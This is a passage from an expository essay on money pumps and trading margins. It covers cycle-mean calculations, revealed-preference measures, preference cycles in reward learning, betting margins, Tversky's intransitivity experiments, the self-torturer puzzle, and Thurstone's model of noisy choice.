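The agent cannot pay more than the difference between the highest and lowest values of *u*, however long the trading lasts. If it ends with the item it started with, it has made money. But if the margin is below the mean of even one closed chain, a subsidising exploiter can repeat that chain, and the agent's loss has no limit.

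Subtracting the $3 margin from the gains of $3, $4 and $2 gives reduced gains of 0, 1 and −1. No route into A or B totals more than zero, and the best route into C totals 1, so *u*(A) = 0, *u*(B) = 0 and *u*(C) = 1.

| Swap | Judged gain | Price must be below | Change in *u* |
|---|---|---|---|
| A for B | $3 | $0 | 0 |
| B for C | $4 | $1 | +1 |
| C for A | $2 | −$1 | −1 |

If the agent judges each reverse swap to be exactly as bad as the forward one is good, it would want more than $5 for any reverse swap, so the exploiter can't profit by reversing swaps. The agent can lose at most just under $1, which it pays to exchange B for C. Before charging for that swap again, the exploiter has to pay the agent more than $1 to give up C.

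The limit applies only to the money the agent loses, not to the quality of the item it ends up with. The function *u* comes from the agent's own judgements, which may be wrong. If C is really worse than B, the agent has paid almost a dollar for a worse item, though the exploiter cannot make it do so repeatedly at a profit. The limit can also be high when there are many items. An agent willing to pay up to $1 per swap could lose almost $99 over the 99 swaps in a route through 100 items before the payments stop.

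### Finding the largest cycle mean

The number of closed chains grows very quickly with the number of items. Ten items allow 1,112,073 cycles that visit no item twice. Longer chains break up into these cycles, and a chain's mean cannot exceed the largest mean among its parts, so only these cycles need checking. That is still over a million to check one by one.

Karp (1978) found a much faster method. His paper looks for the smallest cycle mean, and *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (2026) sets out the version for the largest. Choose a starting item from which the agent can reach all the others. For each item *v* and each number *k* from 0 to *n*, where *n* is the number of items, let *D*ₖ(*v*) be the largest total gain on any route of exactly *k* swaps from the start to *v*. Each round of totals follows from the previous one by adding one more arrow. The largest cycle mean is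 then

max over *v* of { min over *k* < *n* of [*D*ₙ(*v*) − *D*ₖ(*v*)] / (*n* − *k*) }.

In the example, following the arrows of the cycle from A gives a total of 3 at B after one swap, 7 at C after two, and 9 back at A after three. The only earlier total for A is the starting value of 0, so the formula gives (9 − 0) / 3 = 3.

The formula works because a route with as many swaps as there are items must visit some item twice, so it contains a closed chain. Comparing it with shorter routes to the same item isolates what the chain contributes per swap. Karp and Har-Peled both simplify the proof by first subtracting the same amount from every arrow so that the best cycle mean becomes zero, which is the same as applying a margin. LEMON's *Minimum Mean Cycle Algorithms*, the documentation for a software library, states that the smallest uniform increase in arrow lengths that removes all negative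 cycles is minus the smallest cycle mean. Judged gains are lengths with the signs reversed, so this increase is the smallest margin that stops every pump.

Karp's method takes time proportional to the number of items multiplied by the number of arrows. With ten items and an arrow in each direction between every pair, that is about 900 additions. According to LEMON, Howard's algorithm is by far the fastest in practice, although the best known worst-case bound on its running time is exponential.

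An agent choosing a margin needs to know only the largest mean of any cycle, but an exploiter also needs to find a cycle with that mean. Karp gave a short recipe for extracting one from the best route of *n* swaps. *Computable Ergodic Optimisation* (2026) reports that his argument for the recipe was wrong and that nobody noticed for four decades. A corrected version finds a cycle with the largest mean.

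It would be odd for an agent to use this method to set its own margin, because it would have to write down its judged gain for every swap. From that list it could calculate *u* and then trade by *u* with no margin. The calculation is more useful to an outsider who wants to know how exploitable the agent is.

### Pumps hidden in shopping records

Outsiders rarely know an agent's judged gains, but they may know what it bought. Lanier, Polisson and Quah (2026), in *Revealed preference with optimal transport*, calculate how much a trader could make from a list of purchases. In their example, a consumer shops twice for two goods:

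| | Price of good 1 | Price of good 2 | Consumer buys | Cost | Cost of the other bundle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First trip | $1 | $2 | 1 of good 1, 2 of good 2 | $5 | $4 |
| Second trip | $2 | $1 | 2 of good 1, 1 of good 2 | $5 | $4 |

On each trip the consumer buys more of whichever good is more expensive. A trader who knows this can sell the consumer the chosen bundle for $5 and buy the other bundle at the same prices for $4. After two trips, the trader has the same stock as before and $2 more. The consumer could have saved the $2 by making the same two purchases in the opposite order.

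The consumer took the first bundle when the second was a dollar cheaper, which implies a judged gain of at least $1 from swapping the second for the first. The choice on the second trip implies a gain of at least $1 from the reverse swap. The two swaps form a cycle with a mean gain of at least $1. If both gains are exactly $1, a $1 margin is enough to stop the pump.

With a longer list of purchases, the trader can match bundles to dates in any order. Lanier and colleagues define the total money pump as the largest profit from any such matching. They compare it with the behaviour of a quasilinear consumer, who chooses whatever gives the highest utility minus price, so an extra dollar is always worth the same. For any candidate utility function, one can add up how far each purchase fell short of the best available. They prove that the smallest such total, over all utility functions, equals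 the total money pump.

In the example, a utility function that assigns the two bundles equal value implies a waste of $1 on each trip. If it assigns the first bundle $1 more, the first purchase is optimal but the second wastes $2. No utility function brings the total below $2, because the waste is at least *u*(second) − *u*(first) + 1 on the first trip and at least *u*(first) − *u*(second) + 1 on the second. Adding these bounds cancels the utilities and leaves $2. The same cancellation proves in general that the waste is at least as large as the pump. The proof of the other half of the theorem, that some utility function implies no more waste than this, uses optimal transport, the mathematics of problems such as matching bakeries to cafés at the lowest total cost.

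The total waste is a different measure from the margin needed. *Counterfactual and Welfare Analysis with an Approximate Model* (Allen and Rehbeck, 2020) defines *ε* as the smallest amount for which some quasilinear utility function puts every purchase within *ε* dollars of the best available. In the two-trip example, *ε* is $1 and the total waste is $2. The inequalities that define *ε* have the same form as the one in step 3 of the proof above, with *ε* in place of *m*, so *ε* is the largest cycle mean in the purchase data. Either measure can be found with a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly.

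Quasilinear utility is a demanding standard, though. Suppose someone buys one bottle of olive oil at $10 and, after a pay rise, two bottles at $20 each. A trader could buy an extra bottle at the lower price and sell it at the higher one, for a profit of $10. But the buyer has only become richer, and an ordinary utility function with a budget fits both purchases. *A General Revealed Preference Test for Quasilinear Preferences* (2021) gives another such example. It also proves that choices fit a quasilinear utility function exactly when they satisfy cyclical monotonicity, the condition that no one could profit by buying and reselling in this way.

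The olive-oil trader has to spend $10 before earning $20, much as a subsidising exploiter pays for a weak step. Lanier and colleagues note that earlier measures of money pumps gave smaller totals because they counted only cycles that no utility function can explain. The larger total may be too pessimistic as an estimate of real exploitation. Allen and Rehbeck note that the most common criticism of the quasilinear model is that it leaves out income effects.

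Lanier and colleagues show that if prices and purchases follow a stable random pattern, a trader who cannot predict individual purchases eventually makes as much per period as one who knows them all in advance. The trader needs to know only how often each set of prices occurs and how often the consumer buys each bundle.

### Cycles in pooled preferences

Sums around a cycle also limit how well a single scale can represent a group's preferences. In Condorcet's paradox, one majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C and a third prefers C to A, even though each voter ranks the options consistently. Developers of language models face a version of this problem when they ask many people to compare pairs of responses and then fit one numerical reward to those people's choices.

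*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a result from game theory that splits any set of pairwise scores into two parts, provided that reversing a pair reverses the sign of its score. One part consists of differences between single numbers assigned to the items, as with a utility function. The other is purely cyclic, and each item's scores in it average zero. The same split applies to judged gains. For the cycle with gains of $3, $4 and $2, it gives values of 0 for A and B and 1 for C, plus a cyclic part of exactly $3 on every swap. These values and the cyclic part exactly match the utilities and margin from the earlier proof, as they do for any three items. With more items, the cyclic part can differ from swap to swap.

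Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, calculate how far a preference cycle is from fitting a single reward. In their example, three responses form a cycle in which each beats the next with probability two thirds. They convert each probability to log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing, which here is log 2. To fit all three comparisons, the reward differences would each have to be log 2 and add up to 3 log 2, or about 2.08. But reward differences around a cycle always add up to zero, so no single reward can fit all three.

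Their theorem gives a lower bound on the extra prediction error of any single reward whose differences stay within mild limits. The bound is calculated by squaring the sum around each random triple of responses, multiplying by a weight that is smaller when one of the comparisons is very one-sided, averaging the results and dividing by 18. For the three responses, this comes to about 0.012. By symmetry, the best reward gives all three the same score, which leaves an error of about 0.038, so the bound is valid but not tight here.

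The trading margin needed depends on the largest cycle mean, however rarely those items come up in ordinary use, because an exploiter would target that cycle. A small margin can therefore be inadequate even when the average error is low. The theorem averages over all triples, so a large cycle among rarely seen responses hardly affects the average.

Dong and colleagues also found that more detailed descriptions of responses expose more cycles. When the reward model cannot distinguish two responses, it treats them as one, so any disagreement between them disappears. In tests on three sets of real preferences, finer descriptions lost less information but made the remaining comparisons harder to fit with one reward. The total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

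### Margins on bets

The best-known relative of the money pump involves bets. Suppose an agent's credence, or degree of belief, is 0.55 that it will rain tomorrow and also 0.55 that it will not. The agent values two tickets at 55 cents each, one that pays $1 if it rains and one that pays $1 if it stays dry. A bookmaker can sell it both for almost $1.10. Exactly one will pay out, so the agent is certain to lose almost 10 cents.

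With a margin of 5 cents on each ticket, the agent buys only at prices below 50 cents, so the pair costs less than $1 and there is no sure loss. The 5 cents is again the excess divided by the number of trades, here 10 cents over two tickets. In a race with ten horses, an agent whose credences added up to 1.5 would also need a margin of 5 cents a ticket.

Credences that add up to less than 1 cause the opposite problem. If the agent gives 0.45 to rain and 0.45 to no rain, the bookmaker can buy both tickets from the agent for a little over 90 cents and collect $1. A 5-cent margin also prevents this loss, because it raises the agent's selling prices to more than 50 cents each.

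The margin gives the agent separate buying and selling prices, an idea that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* traces to C. A. B. Smith. Bruno de Finetti had argued that degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability, assuming that anyone unwilling to buy a bet at some price would be willing to sell it at that price. Smith questioned this assumption in 1961 and allowed the two prices to differ. In 1991 Peter Walley built a full theory on the idea, in which a person has a highest buying price and a lowest selling price for each bet and may refuse to trade in between.

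*Nonlinear desirability theory* (2022) explains that someone whose buying price is above their selling price will buy high and sell low, for a certain loss. This cycle has only two swaps. For example, an agent that would pay up to $10 for a ticket and sell it for as little as $8 has a cycle with a total gain of $2. With a $1 margin on each swap, it buys only below $9 and sells only above $9.

Walley's basic requirement is that an agent avoid sure loss, meaning that no combination of bets at its own prices guarantees that it loses money. *Improved linear programming methods for checking avoiding sure loss* (2018) gives the formal definition, which allows any number of bets and any non-negative stake on each. An agent avoids sure loss if none of its bets is unfavourable under at least one probability function. In the rain example, a probability of one half plays the same role as *u* in the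 earlier proof. At that probability each ticket is worth 50 cents, and the agent always pays less than 50 cents for a ticket.

Walley also defines a stronger requirement, coherence, which says the agent's buying prices must be as high as its other commitments justify. A flat margin can violate coherence. For example, an agent with a 5-cent margin refuses to pay 97 cents for a ticket that pays $1 whatever the weather. No bookmaker can exploit this refusal, but the agent gives up a sure gain of 3 cents.

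### Larger trades

A margin of 5 cents a ticket prevents the loss when tickets pay $1. If they pay $100, the agent with credences of 0.55 values each at $55 and buys it for anything below $54.95. The two tickets together cost it almost $109.90 and pay $100, so the margin reduces a $10 loss by only 10 cents. The margin would have to be $5 a ticket to remove the loss.

The same problem affects any items that the exploiter can trade in bulk. If judged gains grow in proportion to the quantity, a lap with *k* units of each item gives the exploiter a take approaching

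*k* × (*g*₁ + … + *g*ₙ) − *n* × *m*.

However small the gains in a cycle, a subsidising exploiter can profit once the number of units per trade, *k*, is greater than the margin, *m*, divided by the cycle's mean gain. For example, a 50-cent margin stops a cycle with gains of 30, 20 and 40 cents when the agent trades one unit at a time. With two units, the gains are 60, 40 and 80 cents, and a subsidising exploiter can take almost 30 cents a lap. With three, the gains are 90 cents, 60 cents and $1.20. All of these exceed the margin, so even an exploiter that can only charge can take almost $1.20 a lap.

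A flat margin gives the exploiter a reason to combine small trades into larger ones, because the agent applies the same margin to every trade, whatever its size. In a cycle of three trades, the agent applies the margin 300 times if one unit goes around a hundred times, but only three times if a hundred units go around once.

The exploiter may also combine different swaps. Suppose the agent owns one each of A, B and C, and the exploiter offers to exchange all three at once, A for B, B for C and C for A. An agent that adds up the judged gains of $3, $4 and $2 and subtracts a single $3 margin would pay almost $6 to end up with exactly what it had. An agent that compared the two collections would see that they are the same, but this is harder to notice in a long contract with many items.

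The remedy is to apply the margin to each unit and each swap instead of each deal. A margin of $3 a unit becomes $300 on a hundred units. The gains and the margins then grow together, so combining trades gives the exploiter no advantage. Walley's theory already has this property, because multiplying a bet by any positive number multiplies its buying and selling prices by the same number.

Where the units are not alike, the agent can use a different margin for each swap. The earlier proof still works if step 1 subtracts each arrow's own margin. The agent is then safe if no closed chain's total judged gain exceeds the sum of its margins. For example, an agent could demand $3 on cups and $300 on cars, as long as any chain running through both meets this condition.

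The margin should depend on the value of the goods exchanged, not on the cash payment. If the agent exchanges a hundred mugs for a hundred others, the payment might be only a few dollars, and a margin of 5 per cent of that would be a few cents, but the agent could be wrong about the value of all two hundred mugs.

Bulk trading has practical limits. The exploiter has to find the goods, the agent has to own enough to trade, and a hundredth mug is probably worth less to the agent than the first. Bets and financial assets have fewer such limits. An agent that prefers a flat margin can cap the quantity per trade. If it never trades more than ten units at once, a margin of ten times the largest cycle mean for a single unit is enough, as long as its judged gains grow no faster than the quantity.

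### Cycles too small to charge for

At the other extreme, some cycles have gains smaller than any possible payment. The LessWrong post *Intransitive Preferences You Can’t Pump* argues that an agent with such a cycle can still be safe from money pumps. The money-pump argument works only if every preferred swap is worth some payment. If a dollar is too much, the exploiter can then ask for a cent, and if a cent is too much, for a small chance of having to pay a dollar.

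The post's objection is that an exploiter cannot make payments or probabilities arbitrarily small. To offer a lottery, the exploiter needs a physical way of producing an event with the right probability. Producing a chance of one in Graham's number, an integer far too large to write out, would take an impossible number of coin tosses. An agent will never pay for an exchange if its preferences are too weak to justify even the smallest chance of a payment that anyone can arrange.

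A commenter thought that a lottery ticket would be a small enough payment for practical purposes, with the agent paying $1 only if the ticket won. The reply was that even a one-in-a-billion chance of paying might be too high, because only the agent's own preferences determine how much is too much. But an agent that accepted that chance would lose very little, since three such lotteries a lap would earn the exploiter an average of $1 about every 333 million laps.

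The smallest possible payment protects this agent much as a margin would, but not completely. The agent still prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, so it accepts each exchange when it is free and, according to the reply, would go round the cycle any number of times. According to the post, such an agent is almost indistinguishable from one that values the three items equally, and "you can violate any axioms, but only when it doesn't matter". The difference between the two agents could matter if trading takes time that the cyclic agent fails to count. A margin larger than the tiny gains would prevent even the free exchanges.

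The post's agent is safe only if its preference is too weak to charge for at every quantity an exploiter can supply. If an agent would pay a thousandth of a cent to exchange one unit, and its gains grow in proportion to the number of units, it would pay up to $1 to exchange 100,000.

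## When do thresholds create preference cycles?

A threshold on a single attribute, such as price or salary, can create a cycle of strict preferences, but a threshold on overall value cannot. An agent with a trading margin keeps what it has when the overall gain from a trade is below the margin. An agent with a price threshold may still trade when the difference in price is below the threshold, because it then ignores price and chooses on some other basis.

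### Comparing one attribute at a time

In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), the psychologist Amos Tversky studied a rule of this kind called the lexicographic semiorder. The agent first compares two options on the attribute it considers most important. If they differ by more than a threshold, it chooses the one that is better on that attribute. Otherwise it compares them on the next attribute, much as a dictionary orders words by their second letter when the first letters match.

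In Tversky's example, an employer cares most about intelligence but knows that the test scores are unreliable. If two applicants' scores differ by *ε* or less, the employer therefore chooses the more experienced one.

| Applicant | Intelligence | Experience |
|---|---|---|
| *x* | 2*ε* | 6*ε* |
| *y* | 3*ε* | 4*ε* |
| *z* | 4*ε* | 2*ε* |

The employer prefers *x* to *y* because their intelligence differs by only *ε* and *x* has more experience. For the same reason, the employer prefers *y* to *z*. But *z* is 2*ε* more intelligent than *x*, so the employer prefers *z* to *x*, which completes a cycle. A similar rule can describe Mr. S., the professor who cycled between three posts. He decides by rank when salaries differ by $500, but by salary when they differ by $1,000.

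The employer could avoid the cycle by giving each applicant a total score. If both attributes count equally, the totals for *x*, *y* and *z* are 8*ε*, 7*ε* and 6*ε*, and *x* comes first. If intelligence counts double, all three tie at 10*ε*. If it counts triple, the totals are 12*ε*, 13*ε* and 14*ε*, and *z* comes first. The weights change the ranking, but no set of weights produces a cycle. Applying a threshold to the total gives an ordinary semiorder.

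Tversky also proved that comparing options attribute by attribute avoids cycles only in special cases. In his model, the agent takes the difference on each attribute, applies a function to set how much that difference counts, and adds up the results. With three or more attributes, preferences are transitive only if every function is a straight line, which makes the method equivalent to comparing total scores. With two attributes, the two functions must be the same apart from a change of units. The theorem assumes continuous, increasing functions, so a sharp threshold is a limiting case.

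An agent can therefore have cycles without any threshold, by giving small differences less than their proportional weight. Of the three gift boxes in Schumm's argument, the second is 60 cents worse than the first in coffee, 60 cents worse in jam and $1.20 better in cheese. These differences add up to zero. But an agent that squares each difference and keeps its sign gets −0.36 − 0.36 + 1.44 = 0.72, so it prefers the second box to the first. By the same calculation, it prefers the third box to the second and the first to the third.

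### Tversky's experiments

Tversky used five gambles to test whether people follow such a rule. Each paid a prize if a spinner stopped on the black part of a disc, and nothing otherwise.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

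The cards showed the prizes as numbers but the chances of winning only as areas on the disc, so neighbouring chances looked similar. Tversky expected some people to choose between neighbouring gambles by comparing prizes, and between distant ones by comparing chances of winning or expected values.

He screened 18 Harvard undergraduates in a preliminary session. To qualify, a student had to prefer the higher prize in at least three of the four neighbouring pairs, but prefer gamble e to gamble a. Eight students qualified. They returned for five weekly sessions and chose between every pair of gambles four times in each, for a total of 20 choices per pair. He mixed in other gambles, which made earlier choices harder to remember. After each session, each student played one of their chosen gambles, picked at random, for real money.

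People do not always make the same choice twice, so Tversky used a condition that allows for variation, called weak stochastic transitivity. It requires that someone who chooses *x* over *y* at least half the time, and *y* over *z* at least half the time, choose *x* over *z* at least half the time. Six of the eight students violated this condition, always in the direction Tversky had predicted. The first student, for example, chose a over b 15 times out of 20, b over c 17 times, c over d 16 times and d over e 17 times, but chose e over a 17 times. A statistical test rejected weak stochastic transitivity at the 0.05 level for five students, and the lexicographic semiorder for only one.

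Tversky selected these eight students because they had already shown the pattern, so the experiment does not show how common it is. He also chose gambles that were likely to produce it. He gave 36 other students a single session with three sets of gambles. Thirteen met the screening criterion on the original set, but only 6 did on a set with the steps in probability doubled, and 8 on a set with the steps in prize reduced to about 10 cents. Researchers also dispute whether the eight students really had cyclic preferences. Guo (2018), in *Rationality or Irrationality of Preferences*, found little evidence against transitivity in data from the eight-student experiment and two later ones.

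In a second experiment, 36 undergraduates chose between imaginary college applicants described by percentile ranks for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility. According to the instructions, intellectual ability mattered most, but the ranks might not be perfectly reliable. Fifteen students qualified for the test session by choosing mainly on the other two attributes when applicants were close in ability, and mainly on ability when they were far apart. Tversky estimated each student's threshold from these choices and used it to design a new set of five applicants. In the test session, 30.7 per cent of the students' choices among three applicants formed cycles. The best-fitting transitive model predicted 19.9 per cent, and the lexicographic semiorder predicted 30.2 per cent.

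None of the students in the second experiment had noticed the cycles, and some asked to see the record. One said there must have been a mistake, but called the rule a reasonable way to choose once it was explained. Tversky was reluctant to call such choices irrational, because a simple rule can save effort and usually give good results. He wrote that using such a rule assumes that "the world is not designed to take advantage of our approximation methods", which is false when the chooser faces an exploiter.

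### Trading down the list

Suppose someone with the first student's preferences holds gamble e and would trade any gamble for one they would choose over it. An exploiter offers d for e, then c for d, b for c and a for b, at no charge. Each swap adds 25 cents to the prize, so the person accepts. After four swaps, the expected value of their gamble has fallen from $1.83 to $1.46. They now prefer e to a by a clear margin and will pay something to get it back. Even if they refuse to pay, the exploiter has traded a for e, which has the higher expected value.

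Adding a threshold on the prize would not prevent this. Guo gives the example of an agent that ignores differences in chance of up to 3.5/24 and differences in prize of up to 35 cents. It is indifferent between neighbouring gambles, but it prefers a to c and c to e for the larger prize, and e to a for the higher chance. The exploiter then needs only two swaps to move it from e to a.

The trading rule gives a different result if the agent first works out expected values, because each downward swap then has a negative judged gain and the agent refuses it at any margin, including zero. The margin becomes useful if the agent cannot see the small differences in the chance of winning. The last column of the table shows the agent's judged gains if it assumes that neighbouring gambles have the same chance of winning as the one it holds, but judges the final swap correctly.

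| Swap | Change in prize | Change in expected value | Judged gain if neighbouring chances look equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| e for d | +$0.25 | −6.3 cents | 11.5 cents |
| d for c | +$0.25 | −8.3 cents | 10.4 cents |
| c for b | +$0.25 | −10.4 cents | 9.4 cents |
| b for a | +$0.25 | −12.5 cents | 8.3 cents |
| a for e | −$1.00 | +37.5 cents | 37.5 cents |
| Whole round | $0 | 0 cents | 77.1 cents |

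The cycle mean is 77.1 cents divided by five, or about 15.4 cents. A margin of 15.5 cents on expected value therefore stops the pump, even if the exploiter can subsidise swaps. This margin also makes the agent refuse all four downward swaps when they are free.

Tversky thought that a car buyer could behave like these students. The buyer starts with a basic car at $2,089 and adds power steering, which brings the price to $2,167. A radio for $47 and power brakes for $64 also seem cheap beside the price of a car. After several more additions the car costs $2,593, and the buyer would rather have the basic model than spend $504 on extras. The seller profits without completing the cycle, as long as the buyer signs before comparing the final car with the basic model.

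### The self-torturer

Warren Quinn's *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1990) describes a more extreme case. A person wears a device that passes an electric current through the body. It has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000, and neighbouring settings differ so little that the wearer cannot feel the difference. Each week he may try all the settings, and must then either stay where he was or move up by one and receive $10,000. He can never move back down.

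Each step seems worth taking, since it brings $10,000 and adds no noticeable pain. But at the highest settings the self-torturer is in such pain that he would gladly give up the whole fortune, up to $10 million, to return to 0. Quinn thought most people were like this in some way, because they like to eat but also care about their appearance.

Voorhoeve and Binmore, in *Transitivity, the Sorites Paradox, and Similarity-Based Decision-Making*, recognised Tversky's pattern in the self-torturer puzzle. The self-torturer has a coarse threshold for pain but judges money exactly. When two settings are close, he treats the pain as equal and chooses the one with more money, but when they are far apart, he chooses the less painful one. He prefers each step to staying where he is, unlike an agent that ends up worse off through a series of swaps to which it is indifferent.

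A trading margin does not help if he applies it to these judgements. He wrongly rounds the extra pain of each step down to zero, so he values the step at the full $10,000. Any margin below $10,000 therefore lets every step through. A margin of $10,000 or more keeps him at 0, although the first few steps would probably give him a lot of money for very little pain.

### Can every step feel the same?

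Arntzenius and McCarthy (1997), in *Self torture and group beneficence*, reply to Quinn that the steps cannot all be painless. Suppose the self-torturer describes the pain many times at each setting and then sees a record of his descriptions. He might call one setting "slightly painful" 96.3 per cent of the time and the next one 96 per cent of the time, and call them "moderately painful" otherwise. Since the first and last settings clearly differ, some neighbouring settings must also differ in how often he uses each description. He should treat that difference as evidence that the higher setting hurts more, even if he feels no difference when he compares the two directly.

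Voorhoeve and Binmore argue that Quinn's description is contradictory. If setting 0 causes no discomfort, and each setting feels the same as the one before as the wearer goes up the dial, then setting 1,000 causes no discomfort either. They compare the wearer to a meter that shows only whole kilovolts. If the voltage rises in tiny steps, one of them must change the reading from 0 to 1. Two neighbouring settings may still seem identical when the wearer compares only those two, because his experience of one may depend on the other, or his memory may blend them.

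Tenenbaum and Raffman, in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, reply that the self-torturer may care only about how he feels now, not about how often he would use some description. They also give a case where no hidden difference between the steps could help. Suppose each cigarette carries the same small, independent chance of causing cancer and gives the same pleasure. Every choice is then identical, so no cigarette is a worse choice than the one before it.

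This is a good objection to the idea that there is always a right place to stop, but it does not show that combining the attributes leads to a cycle. Suppose a cigarette gives 50 cents' worth of pleasure and a one in 100,000 chance of cancer. A smoker who would pay more than $50,000 to avoid cancer should refuse every cigarette, and one who would pay less should accept every one. Many people would dislike this all-or-nothing answer, but an exploiter could not use it as a money pump.

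Quinn's puzzle survives in a weaker form if each step causes a slight pain that the wearer can feel. In *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, Elson models a wearer who adds up the value of the money and the pain. Each step adds 5 units of value in money, while the total pain grows by about a third. The tenth step adds about 4.3 units of pain and the eleventh about 5.8, so net value peaks at setting 10. With a margin of one unit on net value, the wearer would stop at setting 9 and miss a gain of about 0.7 units.

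Real preferences are rarely this precise, and Elson accepts that the location of the peak may be vague. He compares the puzzle to the sorites paradox about the heap of sand. No particular step looks like the one that goes too far, but that does not mean all of them are worth taking.

Budolfson (2024), in *Rationality, Choice Theory, Self-Torture, and Coherence*, also defends a combined value function but presents a case that is harder for it to handle. Suppose someone at the best setting is offered $10,000, once only, to go one step higher. The step is worse overall, yet taking the money seems reasonable. One principle that would justify taking it is to prefer an option that is significantly better in one respect and not significantly worse in any other. This is an attribute-level threshold, similar to the principle behind Gustafsson's lottery tickets, which ignores small losses on each colour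 of the wheel. A single step may seem harmless because, on Elson's numbers, it loses only about 0.8 units out of a total of more than 30, but the principle becomes dangerous when someone can apply it a thousand times.

### Plans and patterns

Other philosophers accept that each step is reasonable but look for a reason to stop anyway. Quinn himself argued that the self-torturer should choose a sensible stopping point at the start and keep to it unless he learns something new. Michael Bratman argued that it is irrational to abandon a plan if one can foresee regretting it. Erik Carlson and Chrisoula Andreou have also favoured plans.

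White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, objects that this explains only what is wrong with breaking a plan. Someone who never made a plan could go all the way to 1,000 without breaking one, yet would clearly have gone wrong. White would therefore judge the choices by a plan that it would have been reasonable to adopt at the start, whether or not the person adopted it.

Good plans are also hard to make. Budolfson points out that someone who tries a pain for a few minutes does not learn what it is like to live with for years, or how that compares with being rich. The wearer may not be able to tell that he is near the best setting until he has passed most of the good ones. A strict plan would stop him from using what he learns, while a flexible one would let him justify one more step every week.

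Tenenbaum and Raffman locate the mistake in the whole series of choices. They compare a bearable life to a project such as writing a book, which requires a lot of typing but not on any particular day. A writer can fail to finish even though no single day off was the mistake. In the same way, the self-torturer can ruin his life without any single step being irrational. On their theory, he is permitted to stop at some point, even though the next step looks better on its own.

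These theories could protect an agent that keeps track of where its choices are leading. They are less useful to an agent that considers each offer separately, as one following the trading rule does. For that agent, the judged gain has to include the small losses.

### Combining attributes before applying the margin

The agent can do this by valuing all the attributes in money and applying the margin once, to the total. Small losses in separate attributes then add up before the agent decides whether the total gain is large enough. Even inaccurate weights prevent a cycle, provided they stay the same. An employer who gives experience too much weight may hire the wrong person, but will not pay to go from *x* to *z* through *y* and then pay again to return to *x*.

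Many agents do not have such a scale ready. Thoma (2024), in *Preferences: What We Can and Can't Do with Them*, observes that people usually start from attitudes to separate features, such as wanting less pain or more money, and form an overall preference near the end of deliberation. That preference can misrepresent the attitudes behind it.

Voorhoeve and Binmore suggest a way to build the scale without comparing adjacent settings. For each setting, together with the money it brings, the self-torturer asks how much he would have to be paid at setting 0 to be indifferent between the two. He might need $60,000 to give up setting 11 but be willing to pay $50,000 to avoid setting 749, so setting 11 is better. Because each setting gets one number, the ranking cannot contain a cycle. He should consider the settings out of order, so that he never assesses similar ones in succession. He needs a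 more distant baseline for settings close to 0, and he can repeat the exercise from setting 1,000 to check his answers.

This takes effort, and some of the answers may be little more than guesses. An agent that cannot put a value on an attribute could instead sort it into fixed bands. The employer might treat every intelligence score below 4*ε* as low and every other score as high, and use experience to choose within a band. This ranks *z* first, then *x*, then *y*, without a cycle, because an applicant stays in the same band whoever the rival is. But a tiny difference in intelligence across the boundary can outweigh any amount of experience. The employer must also record each applicant's band once, since retesting before every comparison could move an applicant across the boundary.

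A stricter agent could accept only swaps that improve at least one attribute and make none worse, counting the price as an attribute. This also prevents cycles and requires no weights, but the agent needs an exact measure of each attribute. The self-torturer could measure the current by the number on the dial instead of by what he feels. He would then refuse even the first $10,000, because the current is higher at setting 1 than at setting 0.

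## Does a margin protect an agent whose judgements are noisy?

Valuing every item on a single scale prevents cycles only if the agent gives each item the same value each time. Someone who values a guitar at $300 today may say $310 tomorrow and $295 next week without having learned anything new. An exploiter can profit from these fluctuations by making many offers and waiting for the agent to misjudge one. A trading margin can make such mistakes very rare, but under the usual model of random error no margin prevents them completely.

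### Stable cycles and random errors

If an agent judges every swap in a cycle the same way each time, the cycle is stable, and a margin at least as wide as the cycle mean limits the total loss. But a cycle can also appear because each judgement contains a fresh error. If asked the same questions again, the agent may give answers that don't cycle, or that cycle in the other direction.

The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed the standard model of such errors in 1927. It adds a normally distributed error to each option's average value. If *u*(*x*) and *u*(*y*) are the average values, and *s* is the standard deviation of the error in the difference between them, the agent chooses *x* over *y* with probability

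*P*(*x*, *y*) = Φ((*u*(*x*) − *u*(*y*)) / *s*),

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*. The agent chooses the better option half the time if the options are equal, 84 per cent of the time if they differ by *s*, and 98 per cent of the time if they differ by 2*s*.

In Thurstone's model, the agent chooses *x* over *y* at least half the time exactly when *u*(*x*) is at least as high as *u*(*y*). The model therefore always satisfies weak stochastic transitivity, Tversky's condition that majority choices must not run in a circle. The agent may still choose in a circle when it faces each pair once, but with enough repetitions its majority choices will settle into a ranking.

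The size of the error can vary from pair to pair. *Moderate Utility*, by He and Natenzon, describes an experiment in which prison inmates in Michigan picked the larger of two rectangles. They were right 85 per cent of the time when the shapes were similar, but only 67 per cent when the shapes differed more, although the difference in area was the same. In Thurstone's model, the error was about 2.4 times as large for the less similar shapes. An exploiter would therefore do best with swaps between items that are hard to compare, and the agent needs a wider margin for those swaps.

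### What an exploiter can take

Suppose an agent values two guitars equally on average, and an exploiter offers to swap one for the other at price *p*. The true gain is zero, so the judged gain consists entirely of error. The agent accepts if the error is greater than *m* + *p*, which happens with probability

1 − Φ((*m* + *p*) / *s*).

The exploiter's expected revenue per offer is *p* times this probability. A higher price earns more per sale but leads to fewer sales, so for each margin there is a price that is best for the exploiter.

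| Margin | Exploiter's best price | Chance that the agent accepts | Expected take per offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75*s* | 23% | 0.17*s* |
| *s* | 0.51*s* | 6.5% | 0.033*s* |
| 2*s* | 0.37*s* | 0.9% | 0.0033*s* |
| 3*s* | 0.28*s* | 0.05% | 0.00015*s* |

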